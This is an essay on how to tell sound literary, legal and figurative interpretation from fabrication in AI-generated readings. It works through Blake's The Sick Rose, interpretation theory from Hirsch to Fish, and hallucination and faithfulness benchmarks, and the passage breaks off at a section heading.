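# Telling legitimate interpretation from fabrication in AI readings of literature, scripture, law and figurative language

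## What an interpretation may add to a text, and what counts as making something up

An interpretation explains what a text means, and it nearly always adds something the text does not contain. Critics do this with poems, preachers with scripture, lawyers with statutes, and anyone who explains a proverb to a child does it too. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write all these kinds of readings on request. Much of what they add is ordinary interpretation, which other readers may accept or dispute, but some of it is invented, such as a quotation that appears nowhere in the work. Both are written in the same fluent prose, and because a poem or a statute can support several sound readings, nobody can tell interpretation from invention by checking the output against a single correct answer.

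### Two readings of one poem

William Blake's *The Sick Rose*, from *Songs of Experience* (1794), is eight short lines long. The speaker tells a rose that it is sick. An "invisible worm", flying through a stormy night, has found the rose's "bed / Of crimson joy", and the poem ends: "And his dark secret love / Does thy life destroy."

Suppose someone asks two chatbots what the worm means. Both answers below are inventions for illustration; no model wrote them.

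> *The secrecy reading:* The worm stands for secrecy. A love that has to hide ends by eating away at the person loved.

> *The broken-promise reading:* The worm stands for a broken promise, as Blake makes plain in the line "He swore by dawn to set thee free."

The reading of Blake's worm as a symbol of secrecy is based on words in the poem. Blake calls the worm's love "secret", makes the worm invisible and sends it out at night, though he never says that it stands for secrecy. In *The Craft of Poetry*, their book of letters about short poems, Attridge and Staten (2015) similarly distinguish the association of the rose with perfection, which a reader has to bring from outside, from its association with love, which Blake names in the poem. A study guide, crossref-it.info's *The Sick Rose*, has a related reading that connects the worm's secretive love with shame and guilt about sexuality.

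None of this makes the secrecy reading correct. Staten complains about students who won't accept that the poem is about a worm and a flower, and who insist that the worm's love must really be about human love. A critic like him might well judge the secrecy reading to be weak. But that would be a disagreement about how to read Blake, and both sides would be reporting the poem's words accurately.

The broken-promise reading fails earlier, because Blake wrote no line about swearing by dawn and the chatbot offers no other evidence. False evidence does not prove a conclusion wrong, so someone might still argue for a broken promise on other grounds. But the chatbot's reading has no support, and the invented line gives the reader the impression that Blake supplied some.

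### The terms

A *textual claim* is a statement about something a reader can check by looking at the text, such as who speaks or which words occur. "Blake calls the worm's love secret" is one, and so is the false claim that he wrote a line about dawn. An *interpretive claim* is a statement about meaning that the text can support or undermine but does not logically imply, such as "The worm stands for secrecy."

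Interpretive claims depend on a *frame*, the rules and assumptions a reading works under, such as authorial intention, a school of law or a religious tradition. Banerjee (2016), in *'If she passes the flower of her age . . .'*, places Blake's poem in a long line of religious and libertine verse that used roses and worms as stock emblems. Within that frame, the rose can be a young woman whose lover keeps his love a "dark secret", or the Christian gospel, spoiled by the law of Moses. Attridge and Staten practise what they call minimal interpretation, which keeps to what the poem most directly supports. This would exclude the gospel reading, though they allow other kinds of reading as further layers. *Interpretive latitude*, the range of readings that a text and a stated frame allow, is wider for Banerjee than for them.

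*Fabrication* is content presented as found in, or supported by, a text or source that neither contains nor supports it. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an output is supported by the source it is about. To apply either term, we have to know which source is meant, and this can be unclear even for an eight-line poem by Blake. The opening line ends with a full stop in some editions and an exclamation mark in others. Blake's Notebook draft, as Banerjee notes, has "her secret love", and the published version changed "her" to "his". Whether a chatbot that quotes "her" has misquoted Blake therefore depends on whether the source is the draft or the poem published in 1794.

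Three more terms come from the testing of AI systems. An *annotator* is a person who labels or scores outputs according to written instructions. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring method, that researchers use to compare models. A *model judge* is a language model that scores another model's output. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) used all three. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 open-ended questions about language and literature, each with an ideal answer. Human experts and two model judges then scored the responses of 17 models. On the 40 questions of literary analysis, the stricter model judge gave the answers an average of 83.7% of the available marks for relevance and 36.9% for accuracy. It is evidently much easier for a model to stay on topic than to be accurate, and a reader who judges an answer by its general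 sound will miss the difference.

### Four faults

The clearest fault is **invented evidence**. One LALA question describes Rob and Jane in a bar. Rob, in a bright blue funky shirt, recites a gardener's telephone number from memory. Jane asks where he got "this number", and he replies that he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke works because "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing. GPT-OSS 120B, a model under test, instead said that Rob had bought a vinyl record and given Jane the track number of a song about a gardener. The scene contains no record or song. One model judge, Qwen3 14B, gave the answer full marks for explaining a double meaning, while the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave it zero. The answer did offer a pun on "number", which seems to have been enough for Qwen.

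**Real evidence misdescribed** is harder to catch, because every quoted word may be genuine. Another LALA question quotes Othello's speech beginning "Excellent wretch! Perdition catch my soul" and asks how it demonstrates his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. The speech is Shakespeare's, but Othello makes it before he has any suspicions, and "wretch", as Samuel Johnson explained, was then a term of great tenderness. A model that accepts the question's premise repeats the misdescription. The category that includes questions with misleading premises and altered wording had an average human score of 25.4%, the lowest of LALA's 27 subcategories. Foster and colleagues observe that models often relied on a familiar interpretation in this category without checking whether the passage's wording supported it.

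An interpretation can cite real evidence and describe it accurately, yet still draw **an inference the evidence does not support**. Attridge and Staten try out a reading of this kind in *Reading for the Obvious*, the 2009 version of their exchange on Blake. The capital R in "Rose" might make it a woman's name. Her bed was one of "crimson joy" before the worm arrived, so perhaps she is a prostitute and the poem is a lecture on venereal disease. Staten then tests this reading against the poem and judges the fit "loose at best". He asks why a prostitute's bed would need to be "found out", why the worm flies, why it does so in a storm, and why its love is secret.

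Published scholars often accuse one another of this fault. The critic Michael Srigley traced Blake's worm to the demon lore of the poet Edmund Spenser and the physician Paracelsus. Banerjee concedes that the parallels cannot simply be dismissed, but objects that Spenser and Paracelsus held opposite views of thwarted desire, so Srigley cannot use both to support the same moral. The books exist, and readers can inspect the parallels. The dispute is over how much the parallels show, which checking references cannot settle.

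Last, a reader may present **a defensible reading as the only one**. In a short LALA dialogue, one speaker announces a ton of backstory and the other replies, "Drop the lore man." That could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and an answer must explain both to get full credit. A model that explains only one has invented nothing, and its explanation may be sound. The secrecy reading above is open to the same complaint, because "stands for" implies that no other reading is possible. "Can stand for" would have been safer.

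Of these faults, only invented evidence is always fabrication. Misdescribed evidence is fabrication when the writer uses the text to support something it does not support. A poor inference is a borderline case. It is fabrication if the writer presents it as the poem's own meaning and nothing in the poem supports it, but a reading with thin support is only a weak reading, and the remedy is argument. Overstating a defensible reading is a fault of confidence rather than fabrication.

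### The opposite fault

A judge can also err by marking a sound reading as false because the text does not state it. Some definitions of hallucination practically require this. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) adopts one from Dziri and colleagues, under which an AI response is a hallucination whenever its source cannot fully verify it. This includes opinions and subjective assessments that go beyond the available data. The rule makes sense for a chatbot summarising a company's accounts. But a judge applying it to Blake would have to reject the secrecy reading and most of what critics have written about the poem, and a model trained to satisfy that judge would learn to paraphrase rather than interpret.

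Annotation rules can avoid the problem without becoming lax. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) deals with AI descriptions of images, and it instructs annotators to mark added facts that cannot be verified from the image. "This is a beach in Thailand" counts as a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach. "This is a street in Paris" does not if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, because the tower supports the inference even though the photograph isn't labelled "Paris". The word "secret" supports the secrecy reading in a similar way, but less decisively, since it leaves other accounts of the worm possible, while the tower more or less settles the city.

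### Why "hallucination" does not settle these cases

*Hallucination* is the common word for made-up AI output. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it in the usual way, as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or not supported by external evidence. Researchers commonly distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source cannot confirm. An extrinsic hallucination may still be true. For example, a model that names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* might add that she finished the manuscript in 1797, which may be accurate even though the date isn't in the text the model was given. Some researchers therefore divide unsupported content into factual and non-factual. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, uses *hallucination* only for content that is both unsupported by the source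 and false.

That extra check on the facts confirms the date of a manuscript, but it can't confirm the secrecy reading, because there is no record of what Blake's worm stands for. In the Othello case, the label depends on how much text the judge has. A judge with the whole play would call the claim of jealous suspicion a contradiction, while a judge with only the quoted speech would call it unconfirmed, because the speech doesn't indicate when Othello makes it.

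Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, build their account around this dependence. Their opening example is a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when someone asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call the reply a hallucination, since it contradicts the passage; one who studies general question answering might call it true. Liu and colleagues argue that nobody should give a verdict before specifying a reference world *W* (what counts as true for the task), a view *V* (the part of that world relevant to the input and available to the model) and a conflict policy *P* (which source wins when two disagree). For an input *x*, a truth function then assigns each claim *c* in the output one of three values:

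$$T_{W,P}(x,c) \in \{\text{true},\ \text{false},\ \text{unknown}\}$$

The output hallucinates if and only if at least one of its claims comes out false.

If *W* is the 1794 text and the policy is that print overrides draft, the claim that the poem contains a line about swearing by dawn is false, so the broken-promise reading is a hallucination. The claim that the worm stands for secrecy comes out unknown. Liu and colleagues hold that a judge should mark a claim it cannot evaluate as unknown or ambiguous, rather than automatically as a hallucination. This keeps the secrecy reading from being wrongly called a hallucination, but it also protects the prostitute reading, which contradicts no particular word of Blake's and so comes out unknown too. One could try writing a frame's rules into *W*, but a rule such as "prefer the reading that fits more of the poem" yields degrees of fit, and the function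 can return only true, false or unknown.

In *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, Jing (2026) imagines a historical report in which every citation is genuine and every fact is correct. Its central causal judgment, however, repeats one secondary work without addressing the counterevidence in the primary materials, so the report hasn't done the work that would justify stating that judgment firmly. Jing argues that neither "hallucination" nor "citation error" fully describes this problem.

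### The order of judging

A judge should make the quick, decisive checks before asking whether a reading is persuasive. Otherwise the judge will sometimes reward a well-made invention, as Qwen did with the vinyl record.

1. Fix the text, including the edition, and the frame, and with them the standard the reading has to meet.
2. Split the reading into separate claims and mark which are textual and which interpretive.
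3. Check the textual claims, the quotations and any cited sources. Strike out whatever is invented, then see what support remains.
4. Read the surviving evidence in its context, to catch a genuine passage under a false description.
5. Weigh each interpretive claim by the rules of its field, since a critic, a jurist and a religious scholar accept different kinds of support. A claim does not fail here merely because the text leaves it unstated.
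6. Look for other readings that the same evidence allows, and compare them with how exclusively the writer has put this one.
7. Where judges disagree, find out whether one of them has made a mistake or the text really does divide careful readers. Do this before turning their scores into an average or handing the scoring to a model judge.
8. Decide how firmly anyone may state the result.

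## Choosing the standard a reading must meet

The secrecy reading of *The Sick Rose* reports Blake's words accurately, but that alone does not make it valid. Its central claim, "The worm stands for secrecy", could mean that Blake intended this, that the poem supports it, or that readers today tend to find it there. A judge who never decides which is meant can be unfair without noticing, by citing Blake's life against one reading and then dismissing it as irrelevant when it counts against another. Five twentieth-century theorists offer standards that would prevent this, though they disagree on much, including whether a text has any meaning before someone reads it.

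### The author's meaning

The American critic E. D. Hirsch argued in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) that a text means what its author meant by it, and that this meaning does not change. He used *significance* for the relation between that meaning and something outside it, such as a later reader's life, which can change. Someone who reads Blake's poem and thinks of gay men forced to hide their relationships has found a significance of the poem, not a new meaning, and so has a reader who thinks of an office affair. Hirsch thought criticism needed this distinction because two people who argue over a text must be arguing about the same thing, and only the author's meaning gives them a fixed object. The distinction is still the subject of the introduction to his *The Aims of Interpretation* (1976).

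Nobody can be certain what Blake meant, so Hirsch calls a reading valid if existing evidence makes it more probable than its rivals. A valid reading may still be wrong. The interpreter starts from the narrowest class of writing the text belongs to, which makes some meanings likely, and then adds evidence, looking above all for evidence that would disprove the reading. The history of a word often provides such evidence. No eighteenth-century poet could have meant a synthetic material by "plastic", so any reading of an eighteenth-century poem that depends on that sense is false.

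The narrowest class here is short symbolic lyrics in *Songs of Experience*, and other poems in the collection support the secrecy claim. In "A Poison Tree" a man hides his anger from an enemy, and the anger grows until it kills. In "Earth's Answer" Earth complains of love in bondage and asks whether a sower sows by night. Blake also kept the word "secret" when he changed "her" to "his" between draft and print. So he probably did connect concealment with the rose's ruin. It is less probable that he meant the worm to *stand for* secrecy, since he may have had in mind a possessive lover who has other traits besides secrecy.

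By Hirsch's standard, a chatbot fabricates if it invents evidence of Blake's purpose, such as a letter explaining the worm. It also fabricates if it presents a modern significance as what Blake meant when nothing in Blake supports it.

W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley had attacked this approach in "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), arguing that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a poem. They reasoned that a successful poem shows what the poet was trying to do, and that if the poem fails, a critic who looks for the intention elsewhere learns about a plan rather than the poem. Stefan Collini, introducing the debate in *Interpretation and overinterpretation* (Eco, Rorty and colleagues, 1992), notes that critics developed this doctrine largely on short lyric poems. It therefore applies much more easily to Blake's poems than to a letter or a contract.

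Hirsch has two replies. The first is that an author's meaning includes only what the words can share with other people, so it excludes a private plan that never reached the page. The second is that words mean nothing in particular until somebody means something by them, so a critic who dismisses the author's meaning is really supplying their own. The second reply doesn't show that the author's meaning is the better choice, because a critic could accept it and still prefer their own. Hirsch came to admit this, writing in a passage that Public Discourse quotes that the choice of a norm "belongs to the domain of ethics rather than the domain of ontology". *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* objects that Hirsch models the interpreter on a laboratory researcher. This objection has some merit, since no one can put a figure on the probability that Blake's worm is a possessive lover.

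### The coherence of the text

Umberto Eco encountered the limits of authorial intention in his own novel, *The Name of the Rose*. One character says that haste is what terrifies him most in purity, and on the same page an inquisitor says that haste does not inspire justice. When a reader asked what connection he had meant to draw, Eco admitted he had meant none, because he had added the first exchange in the galley proofs and forgotten the second. Hirsch would have to call the contrast an accident, but Eco decided that the reader was right to wonder, since both remarks are on the page and affect each other.

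In *Interpretation and Overinterpretation*, his Cambridge lectures, Eco (1990) judged readings by what he called the intention of the text, as distinct from the intentions of the author and the reader. The phrase is obscure, but the test he attached to it, taken from Augustine, is clear enough. A reading of one passage is acceptable if the rest of the text confirms it and must be rejected if another passage contradicts it. Eco did not think this test would identify the best reading, but he argued, alluding to the philosopher of science Karl Popper, that people can recognise a bad reading without having a rule for the best one. He called bad readings *overinterpretation*, which means reading into a text meanings that its wording and context do not support.

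He also set three conditions for treating a detail as a sign of something hidden. The detail must have no simpler explanation, it must point to one cause or a small class of causes, and it must fit the other evidence. A copy of the most popular newspaper at a murder scene may well be the victim's, and if it isn't, it points to a million suspects. A unique jewel known to belong to one man is a real clue, and a better one if he cannot produce his own.

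Eco's main example is Gabriele Rossetti, a nineteenth-century writer who believed that Dante belonged to a secret brotherhood of Freemasons and Rosicrucians. Rossetti took their emblem to be a rose with a cross inside it and a pelican beneath, and he looked for all three in the *Divine Comedy*. By Eco's count, the Italian word for rose occurs eleven times in the poem and the word for cross seventeen times, but never together. The pelican appears once, in canto 25 of the *Paradiso* (the printed lecture says canto 36, but the *Paradiso* has only 33). A Christian poem would contain crosses anyway, and medieval writers commonly used the pelican as a symbol of Christ. Rossetti then claimed that another bird in the poem was a pelican, although that bird goes out hunting and the pelican of legend feeds its young on its own flesh.

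Rossetti moves from overinterpretation to fabrication with the second pelican, because he reports something that is not in Dante's text. The scholar Robert Fleissner did something similar with Eco's novel *The Name of the Rose*. To show that it echoes Sherlock Holmes's admiration for roses, he quoted a character who admires a plant and remarks that its bark makes a good infusion, but he left out the words "for haemorrhoids", which come next.

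Eco's conditions make the rose in Blake's poem a poor clue. He chose the rose for his own title because it has so many meanings that it hardly has any left, and he named Blake's sick rose among his examples. "Secret" is a better clue, since it fits with "invisible", with the night, and with a bed that the worm has to find out. Nothing in the poem contradicts the secrecy claim. The claim is slightly weaker on economy, because a real worm also hides in a flower, and only the word "love" clearly needs more explanation than that. Eco would probably allow the claim, as he allowed a much riskier one by the critic Geoffrey Hartman, who heard "die" and "urn" in Wordsworth's "diurnal" and called "trees" an anagram of "tears". Eco pointed out that it is not an anagram, but he judged the reading generous rather than absurd because the poem is about a dead girl.

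Eco distinguished interpreting a text from merely using it. The philosopher Richard Rorty replied that people only ever use texts, and that a text has no coherence until a reader describes it, just as clay on a potter's wheel has only the shape of the last turn. He could cite Eco's own concession that an interpretation builds up the object it then appeals to. Yet Rorty also accepted that a reader who hopes to convince others must account for most of the text. He admitted that, to defend his own reading of Eco's *Foucault's Pendulum*, he would have to explain 39 pages between his two favourite scenes. Someone judging a reading can apply that requirement without deciding whether the text was coherent before anyone described it.

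Jonathan Culler, a literary theorist, thought "overinterpretation" was the wrong word. He said Rossetti had *under*interpreted the poem, because he explained too few parts of it and produced no earlier Rosicrucian texts. Culler also defended extreme readings as more likely than moderate ones to lead to discoveries. He borrowed from Wayne Booth the idea of *overstanding*, which means asking questions a text does not invite, such as what *The Three Little Pigs* takes for granted about laziness or family structure. Eco agreed that overinterpretation can be fruitful but insisted that not every reading is acceptable. His example was a screwdriver, which can open a parcel but cannot serve as an ashtray. Culler seems right about the word, and his questions are harmless as long as the reader makes clear that the answers are about what the story assumes.

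### The reader's standpoint

The circle that Rorty noticed in Eco is much older than either of them, and scholars of interpretation call it the *hermeneutic circle*. *Computational hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) describes it as repeated movement between part and whole, in which a reader uses a line to revise an idea of the poem and the revised idea to reread the line. In Blake's poem, "O Rose thou art sick" might first suggest a garden pest. The "bed / Of crimson joy" then suggests sex, which changes what "sick" might mean. After reading that the love is "secret", the reader might go back to "invisible" and take it to mean hiding. The circle is harmless as long as a later line can still overturn the reader's idea.

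Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher, added in *Truth and Method* (1960) that every reader enters this circle with expectations from their own language, period and upbringing. He called the range of what a person can see from that starting point a *horizon*. He described understanding as a "fusion of horizons", in which the reader's concerns and the text's come together and the reader's expectations may have to change. Eco gives the example of Wordsworth's line "A poet could not but be gay", where a reader today must remember that "gay" then had no sexual connotation.

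Gadamer would accept that the secrecy reading draws on modern ideas about honesty in love, provided the reader lets Blake's words correct those ideas. Here they do. The reading says that the worm's love "has to hide", but Blake says that it is secret, and nobody in the poem forces it to be. The idea that the love is forbidden comes from the reader's horizon. Gadamer left no checklist for judges, but on his account such an expectation would become fabrication when the reader stopped testing it and presented it as Blake's own. Kommers and colleagues accordingly ask that an AI's interpretation identify its perspective, since chatbots tend to write as if they had none.

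Hirsch asked how readers could fuse their own horizon with a text's original one without first grasping the original. If they can grasp it, then the original meaning is available to them. A follower of Gadamer can answer that people do reconstruct the past, but only with their own concepts. This is hard to fault as a description of reading, but it gives a judge no way to choose between two careful readers who have declared their standpoints and still disagree.

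### Guesses and tests

The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur tried to supply a standard in *Interpretation Theory* (1976). He argued that writing separates a text from its author, who is no longer present to correct anyone, so a reader has to guess what the whole means and which parts matter most. There are no rules for making good guesses, but there are ways to test them. Ricoeur adopted Hirsch's reasoning from probability but dropped his reliance on the author. A reading must be more probable than some other reading, not just possible. His model was the courtroom, where each side argues from evidence and a later court may reverse the verdict.

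The secrecy claim must now be compared with a rival reading, such as one in which the lover is possessive. Secrecy explains "invisible", "night" and "secret". Possessiveness better explains the worm that has "found out thy bed" and the love that destroys. Neither explains much about the howling storm. This comparison does not show that secrecy is the better reading. A more modest claim, that secrecy is part of what makes the love destructive, explains just as much and is less likely to be wrong. Ricoeur would not call the original claim a fabrication, because it is still a guess, though a weak one. It would become a fabrication if the chatbot invented the comparison, for instance by stating that critics had considered the possessive reading and rejected it.

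The weak point is how the evidence is weighed. Someone has to decide that "found out thy bed" matters more than "night", and Ricoeur himself says the reader guesses which parts are more important. Lawyers at least share rules of evidence. Stanley Fish examined whether readers of poems share anything similar, and where it comes from.

### The community of readers

In the summer of 1971 Fish taught two classes, one after the other, in the same room in Buffalo, New York. The first dealt with linguistics and criticism, and he left its assignment on the blackboard, a column of scholars' surnames:

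> Jacobs-Rosenbaum
> Levin
> Thorne
> Hayes
> Ohman (?)

Fish added the question mark because he could not remember whether Ohmann had one *n* or two. The second class had been studying seventeenth-century religious poetry. In *How to Recognize a Poem When You See One*, Fish says that he drew a frame around the names, wrote "p. 43" above it, and told the students that this was a religious poem. They began interpreting it at once. They read Jacobs as Jacob's ladder to heaven, Rosenbaum (German for "rose tree") as the Virgin Mary, and Thorne as the crown of thorns. Levin suggested both the tribe of Levi and unleavened bread, while Ohman could be "omen", "Oh Man" or "amen". One student counted letters and found that the most prominent were S, O and N. Hayes was the only name they could not interpret.

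Fish concluded that readers first decide that a text is a poem and then produce its poetic features, rather than recognising the poem by those features. They do this using habits learned from an *interpretive community*, a group that shares ways of reading. He reports repeating the exercise at nine or ten universities in three countries, always with the same result, even when people knew that the "poem" had been an assignment.

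The story is good evidence that training and expectation can produce a detailed reading that a whole room agrees on. Agreement among judges with the same training is therefore weaker support than it looks. The story is much poorer evidence that the words contribute nothing, since Hayes should then have been as easy to interpret as Thorne. Fish insists that any list of names would do, but his substitute list, from the faculty of Kenyon College, includes Temple, Jordan, Star and Church. He gives no results for a list of less convenient names.

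Even the letter count is wrong. In the six names, A, E, N and O occur four times each, while S occurs only three times, as does H. The student's claim was about the text, so it was false regardless of how devoutly the class was reading.

Fish makes a better argument from another Blake poem, "The Tyger". *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?* compares two readings of it. Kathleen Raine thought the tiger plainly evil and cited the word "forests", which she said Blake only ever used for the fallen natural world. Ten years later, Hirsch thought the poem celebrated the tiger and also cited "forests", which he said suggested tall, straight, orderly forms. Fish infers that each critic's reading produced the evidence for it, so appealing to the text cannot settle the matter. That goes slightly too far, because anyone can list the places where Blake wrote "forest" and check whether any contradicts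 Raine's claim. But Fish has a point, because deciding whether a forest counts as "fallen" is itself a matter of interpretation.

Critics have often accused Fish of leaving no reading wrong, and he invited the charge. In *Interpreting "Interpreting the Variorum"*, Fish (1976) wrote that his method "relieves me of the obligation to be right" and demanded only that he be interesting. He later answered that communities reject readings all the time. A student at Johns Hopkins could treat almost any text as a struggle between nature and culture, but could not call it a prophecy inspired by the ghost of her Aunt Tilly. Such rejections come from the profession's current habits, which can change. Fish sketches a reading of "The Tyger" as a lament over indigestible tiger meat and claims that even this could become respectable.

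In Fish's examples, new evidence brings about such changes. An absurd reading of Faulkner becomes acceptable after someone discovers a letter by Faulkner, and an unironic reading of Jane Austen becomes acceptable after a lost manuscript or a contemporary response turns up. Presumably a forged letter would not make a reading acceptable, or not once the forgery was exposed. So Fish's communities, too, depend on the difference between finding evidence and making it up. By his standard, a chatbot fabricates when it breaks its community's rules about evidence or invents the community's approval. The secrecy claim easily meets this standard, because literary critics routinely treat images as symbols.

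### Declaring a frame

A chatbot cannot support its reading with the invented line about swearing by dawn under any of the five standards. Hirsch would object that Blake never wrote it, and Eco and Ricoeur would object that it is not part of the text they are testing. Gadamer would say the reader has stopped listening to the poem. Fish would have to say that the rule against invented quotations is only a convention, but every literary community he describes has that convention.

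These theorists disagree about the blackboard example. For Hirsch, the religious reading is false because the man who wrote the names meant them as an assignment. Eco and Ricoeur would probably reject it too, since "assignment" explains all six names and the question mark, while the religious reading cannot explain "Hayes". Gadamer could fault the students for not letting "Hayes" challenge their reading. Only Fish can call it a competent performance. They divide differently over "haste" in Eco's novel, where Hirsch is the one who has to deny a meaning that attentive readers find in the text.

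Because the standards can disagree this sharply, whoever asks for a reading should first say which standard it must meet. If they don't, whoever judges the reading should do so before judging it. The choice depends mainly on what the person wants to know.

| Question | Frame to declare | Evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|
| What did Blake mean by the worm? | The author's meaning | Drafts, letters, his other poems, the senses of words in 1794 |
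| What can the worm mean in this poem? | The coherence of the text | Every line of the stated edition |
| What might the poem mean to someone keeping a secret now? | A named present-day standpoint | The poem, with the reader's own contribution marked as such |
| How do psychoanalytic critics read the worm? | A named community | What those critics have published |

The table has no row for Ricoeur because his test, comparing a reading with a serious rival, can be used in any row. The choice of standard is less free in law and religion. Ronald Dworkin, for example, requires a legal reading to fit past decisions, and many religious traditions have their own rules of exegesis.

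If nobody has named a frame, the coherence of the text is the safest default standard for a poem, since it needs no evidence beyond the text, which the reader and the judge both have. The reading should then be worded as a claim about the text. "The poem links the worm's secrecy with the rose's destruction" can be supported from the poem's eight lines alone, whereas "Blake attacks secrecy" needs evidence about Blake himself.

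## Splitting a reading into claims and labelling each one

A reading of *The Sick Rose* usually contains more than one claim. For example, "The worm's love is secret, and its secrecy helps destroy the rose" repeats something Blake wrote and then adds something he did not. A single label for the whole sentence would misjudge one of its halves, so once a judge has fixed the text and the frame, the next step is to split the reading into separate claims. Researchers who test AI summaries do this routinely, and their *faithfulness metrics* provide a method and a set of labels. They designed these mostly for news stories and business documents, where a summary has little reason to add anything, and applying the labels to poems produces predictable errors.

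### Claims and support rules

Most of these metrics ask whether the source *entails* a claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the source is. The test comes from natural language inference, an exercise in which a model reads two passages and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Early metrics applied it to whole sentences. *CREDENCE* (2026) credits Min and colleagues with the finer-grained approach. Their FActScore (2023) breaks a long answer into "atomic facts" and checks each one. In slightly simplified notation, the score that *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives for this kind of check is

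$$F_g = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\{g(c, D) = \text{supported}\}$$

Here *C* is the set of claims, *D* is the source, and *g* is the rule for what counts as support. The term in the sum is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other, so an answer with four supported claims out of five scores 0.8. Nearly all the judgement is in choosing *C* and *g*.

A careless choice of *C* can change a reading's meaning. Suppose a chatbot describes the worm's love and then adds, "It destroys the rose." To check that sentence alone, someone must replace the pronoun, and a hasty splitter will write "The worm destroys the rose", but in Blake's poem the worm's *love* destroys the rose's life. "The rose is sick" is also a riskier claim than "The speaker says the rose is sick", because some critics distrust the speaker. One suggestion is that two jealous sister roses are talking. *Literary Axioms*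 (2026), a framework for describing literary works, requires separate judgements about what a character asserts, what a narrator asserts, and what the work itself supports.

Very small claims are easy to check, but an interpretation often lies in the connection between them. "The worm's secrecy makes its love destructive" could be split into "The worm's love is secret" and "The worm's love is destructive". Blake states both, so a checker would pass both and never examine "makes". *LOOMSUM* (2026), which deals with summaries of documents that mix tables and prose, has its judge score such links separately, because a figure and an explanation may each have support while the relation between them has none. Another remedy, in *The Warrant Gap* (2026), is to recheck each small fact with the original claim in view. No single claim size is best for every purpose, and according to *Optimizing Decomposition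 for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), the effect of splitting depends partly on the model that does the checking. For a poem, a sensible rule is never to separate "because", "suggests" or "stands for" from the two things it connects.

Some splitters also discard claims. *TriQua* (2026) has its model extract only objective sentences, meaning ones that an outside fact-checker could in theory find true or false. This suits questions about the world, but in a reading of Blake it would remove "The worm stands for secrecy" before scoring, and the score would cover only quotations and dates. Anyone who saw a high score might assume that it covered the interpretation.

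### Adding up the verdicts

Most definitions of a faithful summary require every part to have support, so the summary's score is the lowest score of any sentence in it. A summary with one unsupported sentence out of three gets 0 under this rule, but 0.67 if the sentence scores are averaged.

People seem to judge a summary by the average of its sentences, even when the definition of faithfulness requires every sentence to be faithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, took four collections of summaries that people had labelled as wholes and had five models label each sentence. On two collections, with all five models, the human labels followed the average of the sentence labels more closely than the minimum. On the other two, this was true with three of the five models. The researchers then reviewed some of the summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had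 flagged the same sentence. Of 78 such sentences, 61 were unfaithful. A reader who finds a chatbot's account of Blake generally sound may therefore pass it even though it contains an invented event.

The strict rule has a drawback when the judge is unreliable, because every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of novel summaries, cut each summary into short segments and required all of them to pass. On texts of about 64,000 tokens (word pieces), this raised GPT-5.2-chat's *balanced accuracy* from 81% to 83%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good items a detector recognises and the share of bad ones, so guessing scores 50%. The weaker DeepSeek-v3 fell from 68% to about 50%, probably because its mistakes on individual segments added up.

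### The generic hearer and the benign hallucination

The support rule *g* has caused problems for longer. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence *s* meets this standard with respect to a source *P* if a "generic hearer" would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the statement "According to *P*, *s*".

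The test applies to what a sentence means in context. If a chatbot has been discussing George Harrison's first solo album and says "he was 25 years old", an annotator checks the claim that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives his birth date and the album's release date is enough, even though the reader has to subtract one from the other. "According to *The Sick Rose*, the worm's love is secret" passes easily, but "According to *The Sick Rose*, the worm stands for secrecy" sounds wrong, which is a fair sign that the claim comes from the interpreter.

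However, the generic hearer does not exist, and real annotators know different things. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but only someone who knows that those films make up the trilogy can confirm the claim. The researchers acknowledged that culture and expertise would affect such judgements, and had five annotators rate each example.

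Three years later, in *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to give the disputed cases separate labels. Their annotators marked a passage in a summary as *Unwanted* if it contradicted the source or had no support anywhere. They marked it as *Benign* if it was clearly a hallucination but world knowledge, common sense or logic supported it, so that a reader would find it acceptable or even welcome. *Questionable* was for cases where "classification may differ depending on whom you ask".

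The new labels changed the results a good deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a hallucination rate of 49% when only Unwanted content counted, 62% when Questionable content was included, and 84% when Benign content was too. Its rank among the ten models dropped from fourth to joint seventh. All the rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. The score of a model that tends to add true background therefore depends heavily on whether those additions count as hallucinations.

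Annotators also found the middle labels hard to apply. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.748 for summaries that were clearly consistent or clearly Unwanted. It fell to 0.58 on a three-way choice that kept Questionable separate and counted Benign as consistent. Detectors at the time scored near 50% balanced accuracy, about the same as guessing. A later prompting method in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) raised even a small Qwen model to 71.9%, so detectors can do better than chance. But "acceptable or welcomed" still depends on the reader's taste, and "depending on whom you ask" doesn't specify what an annotator should look for.

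### VeriGray

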